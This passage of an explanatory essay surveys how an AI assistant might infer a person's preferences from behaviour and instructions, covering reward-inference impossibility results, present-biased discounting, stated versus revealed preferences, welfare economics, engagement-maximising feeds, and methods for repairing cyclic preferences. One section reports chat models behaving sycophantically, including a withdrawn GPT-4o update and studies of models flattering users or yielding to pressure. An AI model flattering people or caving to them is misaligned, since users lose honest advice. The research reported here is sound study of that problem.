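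In any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward yields Mara's policy, so the pair must contain enough information to reproduce everything she does. It therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy. The odd pairs in the table are almost as short as that description. The one on the first row consists of the description plus "give 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else, then choose the highest". The other two are about as short, so all three are close to the simplest possible pairs.

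A sensible pair seems to need more, because it has to specify where she errs and by how much. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as an error, between cultures and within them, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible pair contains a good deal of information that the behaviour does not, and so is longer than the odd ones.

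This last step is only a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. If Mara's brain really does weigh what she wants through a set of biased procedures, describing those procedures may be the shortest way to generate her behaviour. The odd pairs would then have to contain that description and would be slightly longer. Similar reasoning would also cast doubt on physics. Someone could always propose that the universe began with its whole history written into it and that the laws of nature do nothing, but few physicists would give up on simplicity for that reason.

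Their other argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If you take any sensible pair, reverse every reward, and replace the planner with one that reverses its input before using it, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour stays the same. The new description is longer by little more than two minus signs, but an agent that maximised the new reward would work against Mara in everything. Even if the sensible pair were the shortest of all, its opposite would be only a few symbols longer, which is a small difference on which to base a decision about what someone wants. Physicists can accept some ambiguity of this kind as long as their predictions are right, but the assistant needs to know the reward itself to help Mara.

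### What the theorem leaves open

The results about simplicity depend on the programming language used to measure length. Someone could invent a language that abbreviates the sensible pair to a single "0", which would make that pair the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short to write. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

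The theorem doesn't show that preferences are unknowable. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, which observed behaviour can't supply. They call these normative assumptions. One example is that people don't usually want to lose money to arithmetic mistakes. This assumption lets the assistant dismiss some of the readings in which Mara's refusal has nothing to do with errors.

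The theorem is also about behaviour seen from outside. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and must decide whether to call. She should call when she expects to win if she wants money, but when she expects to lose if she wants to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win. If she calls, she may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confident manner that he will. The call fits both rewards, even though they are exact opposites. An observer who could read the procedure in her head could tell which she wanted by seeing whether it used the cards or Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions. Armstrong has since looked for a solution in people's own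 mental models.

What Mara says about her reasons is also behaviour, so it doesn't solve the problem. If she tells the assistant "I just don't trust its figures", a planner has to explain that statement too. She may be reporting her reason accurately, or she may be giving one that sounds more respectable than "I don't like it". The assistant can believe her, and usually should, but it then relies on another assumption it brings to the evidence, that people tend to be right and honest about their own reasons.

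### The walk past the doughnut shop

A designer who accepts that some assumption is necessary can try to write down a realistic one. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. Their model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of something d days away by

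1/(1 + kd),

where k measures how impatient she is. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. From today's standpoint, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so she prefers to wait. When the thirtieth day comes she will want the $100 after all, as with the apples earlier.

The formula doesn't determine what she will do about her own reversals. A naive agent plans as if her future self will share her present ranking, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts that she will change her mind. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two people walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she goes in. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, takes a longer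 route that avoids the shop.

Suppose a doughnut is worth 10, the café meal is worth 24, k is 1, and delay is measured in steps. At the start, the café is 6 steps away and worth 24/7, or about 3.4. The doughnut shop on the way is 4 steps away and worth 10/5 = 2, and another branch is 3 steps away and worth 10/4 = 2.5. Alice heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, now 2 steps away, is worth 24/3 = 8, so she goes in. Beth foresees this switch and takes a detour. Her route to the café takes 8 steps, so at the start the café is worth 24/9, or about 2.7, which is still more than the 2.5 for the nearer doughnut branch.

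Evans and colleagues used the model to infer a walker's preferences from her route. Their program considered many possible walkers, who differed in how much they liked each place, what they believed, how impatient they were, whether they were naive or sophisticated, and how randomly they acted. It gave each one a probability based on how well that walker would explain the observed route. When a walker ended up at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A model that left out temptation would infer that she preferred doughnuts and treat the trip to the café as noise.

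They compared these inferences with people's judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the café, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. But the earlier walks had largely revealed what the walker wanted. In the second, 31 people explained one route and 40 the other without seeing earlier walks, and the walker might be misinformed. These participants more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or a simple preference for one shop over another. The program's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs.

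In the third experiment, which used the three walks with two visits to the doughnut shop, 54% of 50 people inferred a preference for the café. This is close to the program's 0.59, but with a reported margin of 7 points it is also compatible with an even split. The result better supports a weaker claim, that people don't simply assume someone likes best whatever she chooses most often.

All three experiments used human judgement as the standard of correctness. Agreement with human judgement suggests that the program's assumptions are roughly those people make, but not that they are true. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other standards.

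The program relies mainly on the normative assumption that a walker's preference is her ranking before discounting, 24 for the café against 10 for the doughnut, and that discounting gets in the way of it. Someone could equally count the impatience as part of what Alice wants, so that at the door she prefers a doughnut now to a better lunch two steps later. Both accounts predict the same steps on every walk, so observing more walks could not show which is right. But an assistant planning Alice's route would send her on the detour if it followed her ranking before discounting, and would let her pass the shop if it counted her impatience as part of her preference. Rawls and Parfit disagreed about much the same normative question.

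### When the bias is known

Even if a designer counts discounting as an error and knows exactly how the person discounts, the assistant can't in general work out what she wants by removing the discounting from her behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

In one example, a person can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. These steps are worth −1, −16 and 30 to her, and going home instead of buying or exercising is worth 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start, because its value is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, a sophisticated one doesn't buy it, and a "resolute" one, who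 sticks to the plan she made at the start, buys it and exercises.

The naive person's behaviour also fits a different reward function, in which signing up gives her a small pleasure worth 1, and exercising is worth −1 and brings no later benefit. She buys the membership for the pleasure of signing up, then goes home instead of exercising. Her choices and the margins between her options are the same as before, so she would behave the same way under either reward function even if her choices were noisy.

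| | Signing up | Exercising | Later benefit | Best plan without discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | −16 | 30 | Sign up and exercise (total 13) |
| Second reward function | 1 | −1 | 0 | Sign up and go home (total 1) |

An assistant trying to serve her undistorted preference would push her to go to the gym in the first case and leave her alone in the second. It could watch her at this gym forever without learning which case it was in. Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment of the kind they study, in which every sequence of choices ends. Their result concerns behaviour within one such environment, so watching her elsewhere could narrow the possibilities. For example, if she had once paid for a class at a place that offered no membership, that would be evidence against the second reward function.

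### Stating or showing

An assistant built on a language model rarely runs any of these algorithms. It has to infer Mara's preferences from her instructions and perhaps from a record of what she has done. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested which of the two is more informative.

Ellis and Huang asked adults in the United States to choose between two lotteries 13 times and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices. Ellis and Huang gave one agent a participant's first 13 choices and another agent only her instructions, and counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could earn money from the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write good instructions. The analysis covers 267 people and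 excludes 6 whose instructions were useless and 23 who had pasted text into them.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between written instructions and choices is statistically reliable but small, and two well-chosen past choices were enough to match the instructions. Much of the gap seems to arise because preferences are hard to put into words, since an AI describing the same choices did better than the person who made them. Choices worked better for 46% of people, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two did equally well for the rest. People were poor judges of which worked better for them. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% handed the decision to the better agent,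 which isn't reliably better than chance.

People with inconsistent preferences were harder to predict, whether the agent had their instructions or their choices. Some of the lotteries tested for a well-known inconsistency, in which people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory the preference shouldn't change. Each additional inconsistency of this general type was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with choices, so the advantage of having choices was largest for the people whose preferences conflict most.

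Ellis and Huang scored both agents by what the person chose next, which made the revealed preference the right answer by definition. Their result therefore doesn't show that an assistant should trust what people do over what they say. The scoring seems fair for lotteries, but suppose a smoker's assistant has a record of his purchases and a note that reads "don't buy me cigarettes". The record predicts his next purchase better, so an assistant scored this way would score better by ignoring the note. Ellis and Huang leave such cases to future research, and acknowledge that the true preferences of people who are biased towards the present may be unclear.

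Language models already have to decide these cases. For about a quarter of the new choices, a participant's instructions and her past choices pointed to different lotteries. When Claude had both, it followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them in 49% of the conflicts it faced. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they didn't test this. If Mara had let her assistant do her books every month since spring and wrote tonight that it must not touch them, whether it obeyed could depend on which company's model it ran on.

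## Discounting choices made under distorting conditions

An assistant could resolve a conflict between two of a person's instructions by attributing one to bad circumstances and acting on the other. But behaviour alone can't show which choices express a preference, so the assistant needs some other reason to discard one. For example, on a quiet Sunday Mara tells her assistant to keep the accounting program away from her books, and at eleven on the night of the deadline she tells it to run the program. Most people would probably discard the second instruction, which she gave in a panic, but her being in a hurry may not be a good enough reason.

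### Recording the condition along with the choice

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that starts from a fuller record of people's choices. Economists normally record which options a person had and which one she took. Bernheim and Rangel also record the choice condition, a feature of the situation that can change what she takes without changing what she can have. Defaults, the order of a list and when she decides can all be choice conditions.

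It can be hard to tell whether a feature belongs to the condition or to the option. Erna's choices about the apple stopped looking contradictory once taking the last piece of fruit counted as a different act. But no two situations are exactly alike, so without some limit this move would remove every contradiction, and no past choice would be a guide to the next one. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what stays the same when somebody else chooses on the person's behalf. If an assistant picks a red car for Mara, the car is still red, so colour belongs to the option. It is no longer a car that Mara picked at eleven at night, so the hour belongs to the condition.

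Their rule then counts option x as unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y under any condition when x is available. She doesn't have to choose x every time, because she may prefer a third option to both.

### Mara's choices when rested and when rushed

Suppose Mara can have the program do her accounts, hire an accountant who takes late jobs for a high fee, or file late and pay the fine. Over several months, her assistant records what she chooses from different sets of these options.

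| Options available | Rested | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Program, accountant | Accountant | Program |
| Accountant, late filing | Accountant | Accountant |
| Program, late filing | Late filing | Program |
| All three | Accountant | Program |

Mara never files late when she could hire the accountant, so hiring the accountant is unambiguously better than filing late. The rule doesn't rank any other pair. She prefers the accountant to the program when rested and the reverse when rushed, and her preference between the program and filing late also depends on whether she is rested or rushed. So the assistant knows not to file late if it can get the accountant, but it doesn't know whether to run the program.

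If the assistant deletes the rushed column, it can again rank all three options, with the accountant first, late filing second and the program last. If it deletes the rested column instead, the program ranks first, the accountant second and late filing last. The table contains no reason to prefer one deletion over the other.

The rule can't rank options in a circle. Suppose A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A. Someone offered all three couldn't choose B, because A is available, or C, because B is, or A, because C is. But she has to choose one of them, even if one of the options is to do nothing.

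This helps the buyer of Christmas ornaments, who preferred box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. If she takes box 1 when she sees all three, then box 1 is unambiguously better than box 2, and box 2 is unambiguously better than box 3, but boxes 1 and 3 remain unranked. Her assistant can bring back box 1 because neither of the other boxes is unambiguously better.

The rule also never overrules a choice that remains on record. If Mara picks the program under some condition, nothing else she could have had on that occasion counts as unambiguously better. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property ranks more pairs, and they accept the resulting ambiguity. One of their examples is a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Perhaps strawberry is best for her and the crowded shelf put her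 off, or perhaps she is better off with nothing. On their view, her choices alone support both judgements.

The drawback is that further records can only remove rankings. A single odd choice in December can cancel a ranking that dozens of earlier choices supported, so an assistant that watches Mara for longer will have fewer rankings unless it can delete some of the records.

### What can justify a deletion

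The assistant might keep whatever Mara chooses most often, but Bernheim and Rangel have two objections to this rule. First, there are many ways to count, because an observer can split one condition into as many variants as she likes. Second, a rare condition may be the best one for deciding, for instance if someone understands her options only when a friend explains them in a particular way.

Asking Mara which of her choices should count seems more promising, but it leads to a circular argument. If she says on Sunday that her panicked instructions shouldn't count, she has expressed a meta-preference, which many people would accept as decisive. Bernheim and Rangel point out that her answer is one more choice, which she also makes away from the pressure of the deadline. It can show that such choices are the better guide only if we already assume they are. Asking which of her answers should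 count repeats the problem one level up.

The ground Bernheim and Rangel accept for discounting a choice is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. They don't fault what she chose given that understanding. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, though they know that the traffic comes from the right. A pedestrian who does this thinks she is choosing to cross an empty road, which isn't one of her options, so nobody infers that she prefers to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel therefore define a mistake as a choice that was made under a suspect condition and is contradicted by the person's choices under sound conditions.

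Evidence of misunderstanding can come from outside the record of choices. Suppose someone makes one choice after hearing all the information aloud and another when part of it is in writing. If the room was dark, or if an eye test shows that he can't see, the first choice is the better guide. Sometimes a simple test of knowledge or the person's own statement that he overlooked something is enough. Where the evidence is limited, Bernheim and Rangel would delete the choice provisionally and check how much the ranking depends on it.

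By this standard, hurry alone doesn't disqualify the instruction Mara gave at eleven at night. If she had forgotten that the accountant takes late jobs, she misunderstood her options, so the assistant has a reason to delete the choice. If she remembered the accountant, knew his fee and still wanted the program, the assistant keeps the choice on record.

Her calm instruction on Sunday may be the one to delete, because she believed then that the program errs 30% of the time, when the true figure is 2%. Bernheim and Rangel treat wrongly forecasting the consequences as a way of misperceiving the options, so a calm choice based on a false belief is as suspect as a rushed one. Deleting the instruction doesn't by itself justify running the program, since a process preference could lead her to refuse even if she knew the right figure. The assistant would need to see what she chooses once she knows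 it.

If the choices in both columns are suspect, the record contains no reliable evidence of what the person prefers. For people with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, and they acknowledge that this is paternalism. An assistant has little excuse for substituting other people's choices for a tired shopkeeper's when it could correct her beliefs and let her choose again.

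### Whether there is a rational self beneath the errors

Bernheim and Rangel's method belongs to behavioural welfare economics, in which economists try to judge what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise a common approach in this field, which is to treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct the preferences the person would have acted on if she had reasoned correctly. They object that this assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that interferes with its choices. Nobody has described the psychology of this inner agent, and economists who use the approach just assume that it is rational.

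The objection is strongest when people understand everything and still choose inconsistently. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, cited by Infante and colleagues, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug and said at which of the same prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

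Other cases have a clear standard of error. Some energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to call this a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever anybody thinks of them. There is no similar standard for ranking a mug against $5, or an apple against a chocolate bar.

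Their main targets are Sunstein and Thaler, who favour "nudges" that steer people towards better choices, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Sunstein and Thaler call decisions bad if people wouldn't have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. This definition covers much more than misunderstanding. A student might know everything about the mug, have unlimited time to think, and still feel a loss more keenly than a gain.

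Bernheim and Rangel wrote before this critique appeared, but their framework suggests a reply. They define what is better for a person by what she chooses, and explicitly avoid claims about her underlying objectives. An observer can find out that Mara had forgotten the accountant without assuming anything about an inner rational Mara. The observer needs only evidence that she misunderstood her options and the assumption that choices based on a correct understanding are a better guide.

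This answers the critique but leaves many conflicts unresolved. Suppose a student would choose $5 over the mug, but would refuse to sell the mug for $5 once she owned it. She understood her options both times, so the rule discards neither choice and ranks neither the mug nor the $5 above the other. The method doesn't require an inner rational agent here because it doesn't decide between her preferences.

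In harder cases, discounting a choice may require a standard for what counts as distortion. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated drug use causes a forecasting system in the brain to malfunction around cues such as the sight of the drug, and they would discard choices made in the presence of those cues. To call this a malfunction, they need some idea of what a correct forecast would be. The error seems easy to identify when an addict expects far more pleasure than he gets. But if he forecasts the pleasure accurately and still wants the drug, a critic could fairly ask whose standard he has failed to meet.

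*The econ within or the econ above* offers a different defence, based on a distinction between procedural and structural rationality. Broadly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, while structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural account, making someone's preferences coherent doesn't require a second reasoner inside her. But there is usually more than one way to make them coherent. The student could remove the inconsistency by valuing the mug at either $3.12 or $7.12 throughout.

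A person may not even have a settled preference to recover. Sunstein and Thaler themselves say that customers who take whatever a cafeteria displays most prominently lack well-formed preferences among the dishes. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) extend the point to AI systems, arguing that people form their preferences partly by interacting with them. If so, an assistant that asks Mara about the program in two ways may help create both of the answers it then has to reconcile. Sugden, one of the critics, prefers a standard based on people's opportunities to choose.

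### An impulsive and a deliberate self sharing a feed

Designers of social media have to decide which choices to discount for very large numbers of users. A company that selects posts for a user sees what she clicks on and how long she stays. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) ask what happens if a company sincerely wants to benefit its users but assumes that longer sessions mean greater benefit. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that somebody would take it away.

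In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item in the feed, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability p, regardless of what the deliberate self wants. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the feed, and it correctly anticipates what the impulsive self will do.

The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of what the user could have done with the time. Until the deliberate self has had enough, it views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps the user scrolling for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These bring the deliberate self no value and still cost W each. Adding the two parts gives

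expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't open the feed, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so the deliberate self wants five items on average. The company then makes its posts harder to stop watching but no more valuable.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
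|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

Each additional item reduces her benefit by one unit. The company sees engagement double, then sees her quit without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, as it does here, the longest sessions always leave the user with a benefit of zero.

The company could also have lengthened her sessions by making the feed better. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, the deliberate self wants eight items on average, and she gains 8. Sessions also average eight items in the third row of the table, where she gains only 2. The company can't use average session length to tell these cases apart.

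The same posts may be both harder to resist and more valuable. Suppose each item is worth 2 + p instead of 2, with everything else unchanged. The user's benefit then rises with p until p is about 0.55, where she gains roughly 6.5 from sessions of about six items. As p rises further, sessions get longer and her benefit falls, reaching zero at about 14.5 items. If p is below about 0.55, a company that made its feed less compelling would therefore hurt its users.

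Engagement can be a misleading measure of benefit even when a person has no impulsive self. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very hard to resist and all of it is about equally valuable. To find out whether this holds, a company could survey users and check whether those with longer sessions are more satisfied. It could also compare how long people want to stay with how long they actually stay. If they planned to stay 40 minutes and stayed 70, the gap gives some idea of how much of the session was due to the impulsive self.

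The model doesn't establish that the deliberate self should prevail. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that its preferences are the user's actual ones. The model also discounts choices that don't come from misunderstanding, since the deliberate self knows exactly how the feed works and still can't leave. They could answer that automatic scrolling isn't a choice at all, because the user moves on without considering whether to stop. Bernheim and Rangel partly allow for this, since they count impairments that keep people from doing what they decided to do as possible grounds for deleting a choice. But someone who pauses after every post, thinks about leaving and stays has made a choice, and discounting it requires a different reason.

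### What Twitter's ranking amplified

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment comparing what Twitter selected for people with what those people said they wanted. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed, mixed the two sets in random order and asked the person about every tweet.

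People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system, so comparing ranked tweets with recent ones for the same person shows what the ranking adds to her own choices about whom to follow. At the time, the ranking worked by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or spending at least two minutes on it. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones, in standard deviations, as judged by the participants.

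| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Political one-sidedness | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |

Most of these effects are modest, but the one for anger is large given that only the selection of tweets changed. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4, rather than readers, labelled the tweets. Readers reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranked tweets. Milli and colleagues had expected happiness to rise and the other three to fall, on the theory that a company keeps its users by pleasing them.

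The participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. They didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking had selected, although Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks their feed. So for political tweets, revealed and stated preferences conflict. This doesn't show that the stated preferences are the better guide. People may be too embarrassed to admit that they enjoy political fights, and nobody measured whether they were better off without the tweets.

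Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the tweets she said she valued most. It contained less anger, one-sidedness and hostility towards opponents, but it may have contained more tweets that agreed with the reader's views. A person who calmly picks the tweets she values can shut out disagreement along with abuse, and she might regret that too. Milli and colleagues conclude that a ranking should balance engagement and stated preferences rather than rely on stated preferences alone.

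### Assistants that flatter

A chat assistant faces a similar conflict when a user wants praise now but needs an honest opinion. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers commonly train chat models on human ratings of their answers. A rating captures what someone likes at the moment of reading, so if people tend to like agreement, the training will reward it.

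In experiments that Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, people who received flattering answers about their conflicts with others became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the assistant again, so a developer who went by those ratings would have kept the flattery. The ratings don't fit neatly into Bernheim and Rangel's category of misunderstanding, which covers someone who mistook the flattery for an impartial opinion but not someone who knowingly wanted a sympathetic ear.

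Knowing more about a user may help an assistant flatter her more effectively, or it may give the assistant better grounds for disagreeing. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine language models with and without a short description of an invented user, including age, job and personality. Another model compared the two answers on each quality. If the description made no difference, the personalised answer would rate higher half the time.

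When users asked for personal advice, the personalised answer was more emotionally supportive in 66% of comparisons and more hedged in 70%. But it was more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so the models challenged users more when they knew something about them. In debates, by contrast, when the user stated an opinion about the model's argument, the personalised reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons.

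Kelley and Riedl also wrote 250 scenarios in which a long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. In one, a person wants to get fit without injury but strongly prefers extreme workouts to gradual training. One copy of the model Qwen3 defended the goal for ten rounds while another copy, playing the user, argued for the immediate preference. The odds that the defender gave way rose by a factor of about 1.4 per round. A description of the user made no significant difference by itself, but the defender gave way significantly more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience that fitted the description.

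These results measure how long a model holds to a goal under pressure, but not whether it should. Kelley and Riedl stipulated in every scenario that the long-term goal was the user's genuine objective. Outside an experiment, that is often uncertain. Suppose a user says that she has tried gradual training three times, got bored and quit within a month, and that hard workouts are the only kind she has ever kept up. An assistant that changes its advice may have given in to persistence or learned something important about her. The study also involved no human users, and a language model did the judging.

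### When the immediate choice is the better guide

None of these experiments shows the immediate choice serving someone better, and none could easily have done so. Milli and colleagues compared the feeds with what people said they wanted, and Kelley and Riedl decided in advance which preference was genuine. A fair test would need a measure of benefit that is independent of both preferences, such as how people are doing months later.

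There are good reasons to expect that a choice made under distorting conditions will sometimes be the better informed one. Bernheim and Rangel mention the view that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and think about it too abstractly from a distance. Suppose a patient calmly decides in March to have a tooth drilled without an anaesthetic, then asks for one in the dentist's chair, in pain and under pressure. In March she didn't know how much the drilling would hurt, so if either choice rests on a misunderstanding, it is the earlier one.

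It is harder to decide whether to discount choices made while hungry. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, like a chocolate bar, than those who chose just after lunch. The hungry worker may have the better idea of what she will enjoy if the snack arrives in the late afternoon, but her hunger probably misleads her if it arrives after lunch. In both cases, workers know the snacks and their own daily hunger well, so it is hard to say that anyone has misunderstood the options.

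The patient's assistant should therefore let her have the anaesthetic, unless she foresaw the pain and had a reason to refuse that still holds, such as a past addiction to painkillers. In the snack case, an assistant can identify no misunderstanding and has no reason to discard either choice. The same is true of Mara if she knows the program's real error rate, remembers the accountant, and still wants the program at eleven at night but not on Sunday. Her assistant then has to keep both instructions and either find a way to weigh them or ask her again.

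## Combining contradictory preferences into one ranking

When Mara's assistant has no good reason to discard either of two conflicting instructions, it can try to weigh them. Several methods turn contradictory preferences into one consistent ranking, but they can produce different rankings from the same preferences.

### Repairing a circle of three preferences

Suppose that on the night of the deadline Mara can let the software do her accounts, do them by hand and file a few days late, or ask the tax office for an extension. She prefers the software to late handwork with a strength of 5, because it avoids the fine. She prefers late handwork to an extension with a strength of 3, because an extension would leave the job hanging over her for weeks. But she also prefers an extension to the software with a strength of 2, because an extension would avoid the fine without making her use software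 she distrusts.

The simplest repair is to delete the weakest of the three comparisons, which leaves the software first, late handwork second and the extension third. But the deleted comparison is the only one that her distrust of the software decided, so the assistant would run the software as if she had never objected to it.

HodgeRank, a method that Jiang, Lim and colleagues published in 2011, keeps every preference and gives each option a score. It fits the scores by least squares, so that the differences between them match the strengths of the preferences as closely as possible.

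The scores can fit perfectly only if the strengths of the preferences add up. If Mara prefers the software to handwork by 5 and handwork to an extension by 3, she should prefer the software to an extension by 8. She actually prefers the extension to the software by 2, a discrepancy of 10. Least squares takes a third of this discrepancy off each of the three comparisons.

| Comparison | Strength | Difference in scores | Left over |
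|---|---|---|---|
| Software over handwork | 5 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Handwork over extension | 3 | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| Extension over software | 2 | −1.33 | 3.33 |

The software scores 1, the extension −0.33 and handwork −0.67. The software is still first, but the extension is now above handwork, although Mara prefers handwork when she compares the two directly. Handwork comes last because it loses so heavily to the software. When someone has compared every pair, a shortcut gives the same scores by subtracting the total strength of an option's losses from the total strength of its wins and dividing by the number of options. For the software this is (5 − 2)/3 = 1.

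HodgeRank also measures how contradictory the preferences are. The squared strengths sum to 25 + 9 + 4 = 38, and the squares of what remains after subtracting the differences in scores sum to about 33.3. So about 88% of the squared strength is cyclic, and the scores account for the other 12%. Jiang and colleagues explain that when the cyclic part is large, the data may have no reasonable overall ranking. An assistant might act on the scores if the cyclic part were 5%, but at 88% it would have good reason to ask Mara first.

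The answer also depends on small differences in strength. If her distrust were 3.5 instead of 2, the weakest comparison would be handwork over an extension. Deleting that comparison would put the extension first and keep the program away from her books. Least squares would still put the software first until her distrust exceeded 4, and then switch to the extension. An assistant probably couldn't measure anyone's distrust that precisely.

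### What a repair should preserve

Since the methods disagree, it helps to have criteria for a good repair. The pseudonymous researcher niplav (2023) compares two methods on seven criteria, with the proofs in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*. The study represents preferences as arrows from each preferred option to the less preferred one. One method looks for the consistent ranking that requires adding or removing the fewest arrows. The other is HodgeRank with every preference strength set to 1. Neither takes differences in strength into account, so the results don't necessarily apply to the two repairs of Mara's circle.

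| Criterion | Fewest changes | HodgeRank with equal strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Can produce every consistent ranking | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves a consistent ranking unchanged | Yes | Yes |
| Quick to compute for many options | No | Yes |
| Gives a single answer | No | Only if it may leave ties |
| Gives a manageable number of answers | No | Only if it may leave ties |
| Every consistent part survives in at least one answer | No | No |
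| If every option in one group beats every option outside it, the group stays on top | Yes | Not proved |

Without preference strengths, neither method can pick a best option for Mara. Reversing any one of her three arrows produces a consistent ranking, so the first method returns three rankings, each with a different option on top. HodgeRank gives all three options the same score. niplav also ran the first method on every possible diagram with five options, including diagrams with missing comparisons. Only about 10% of them had a single best ranking, and the average number of tied rankings was 9.4.

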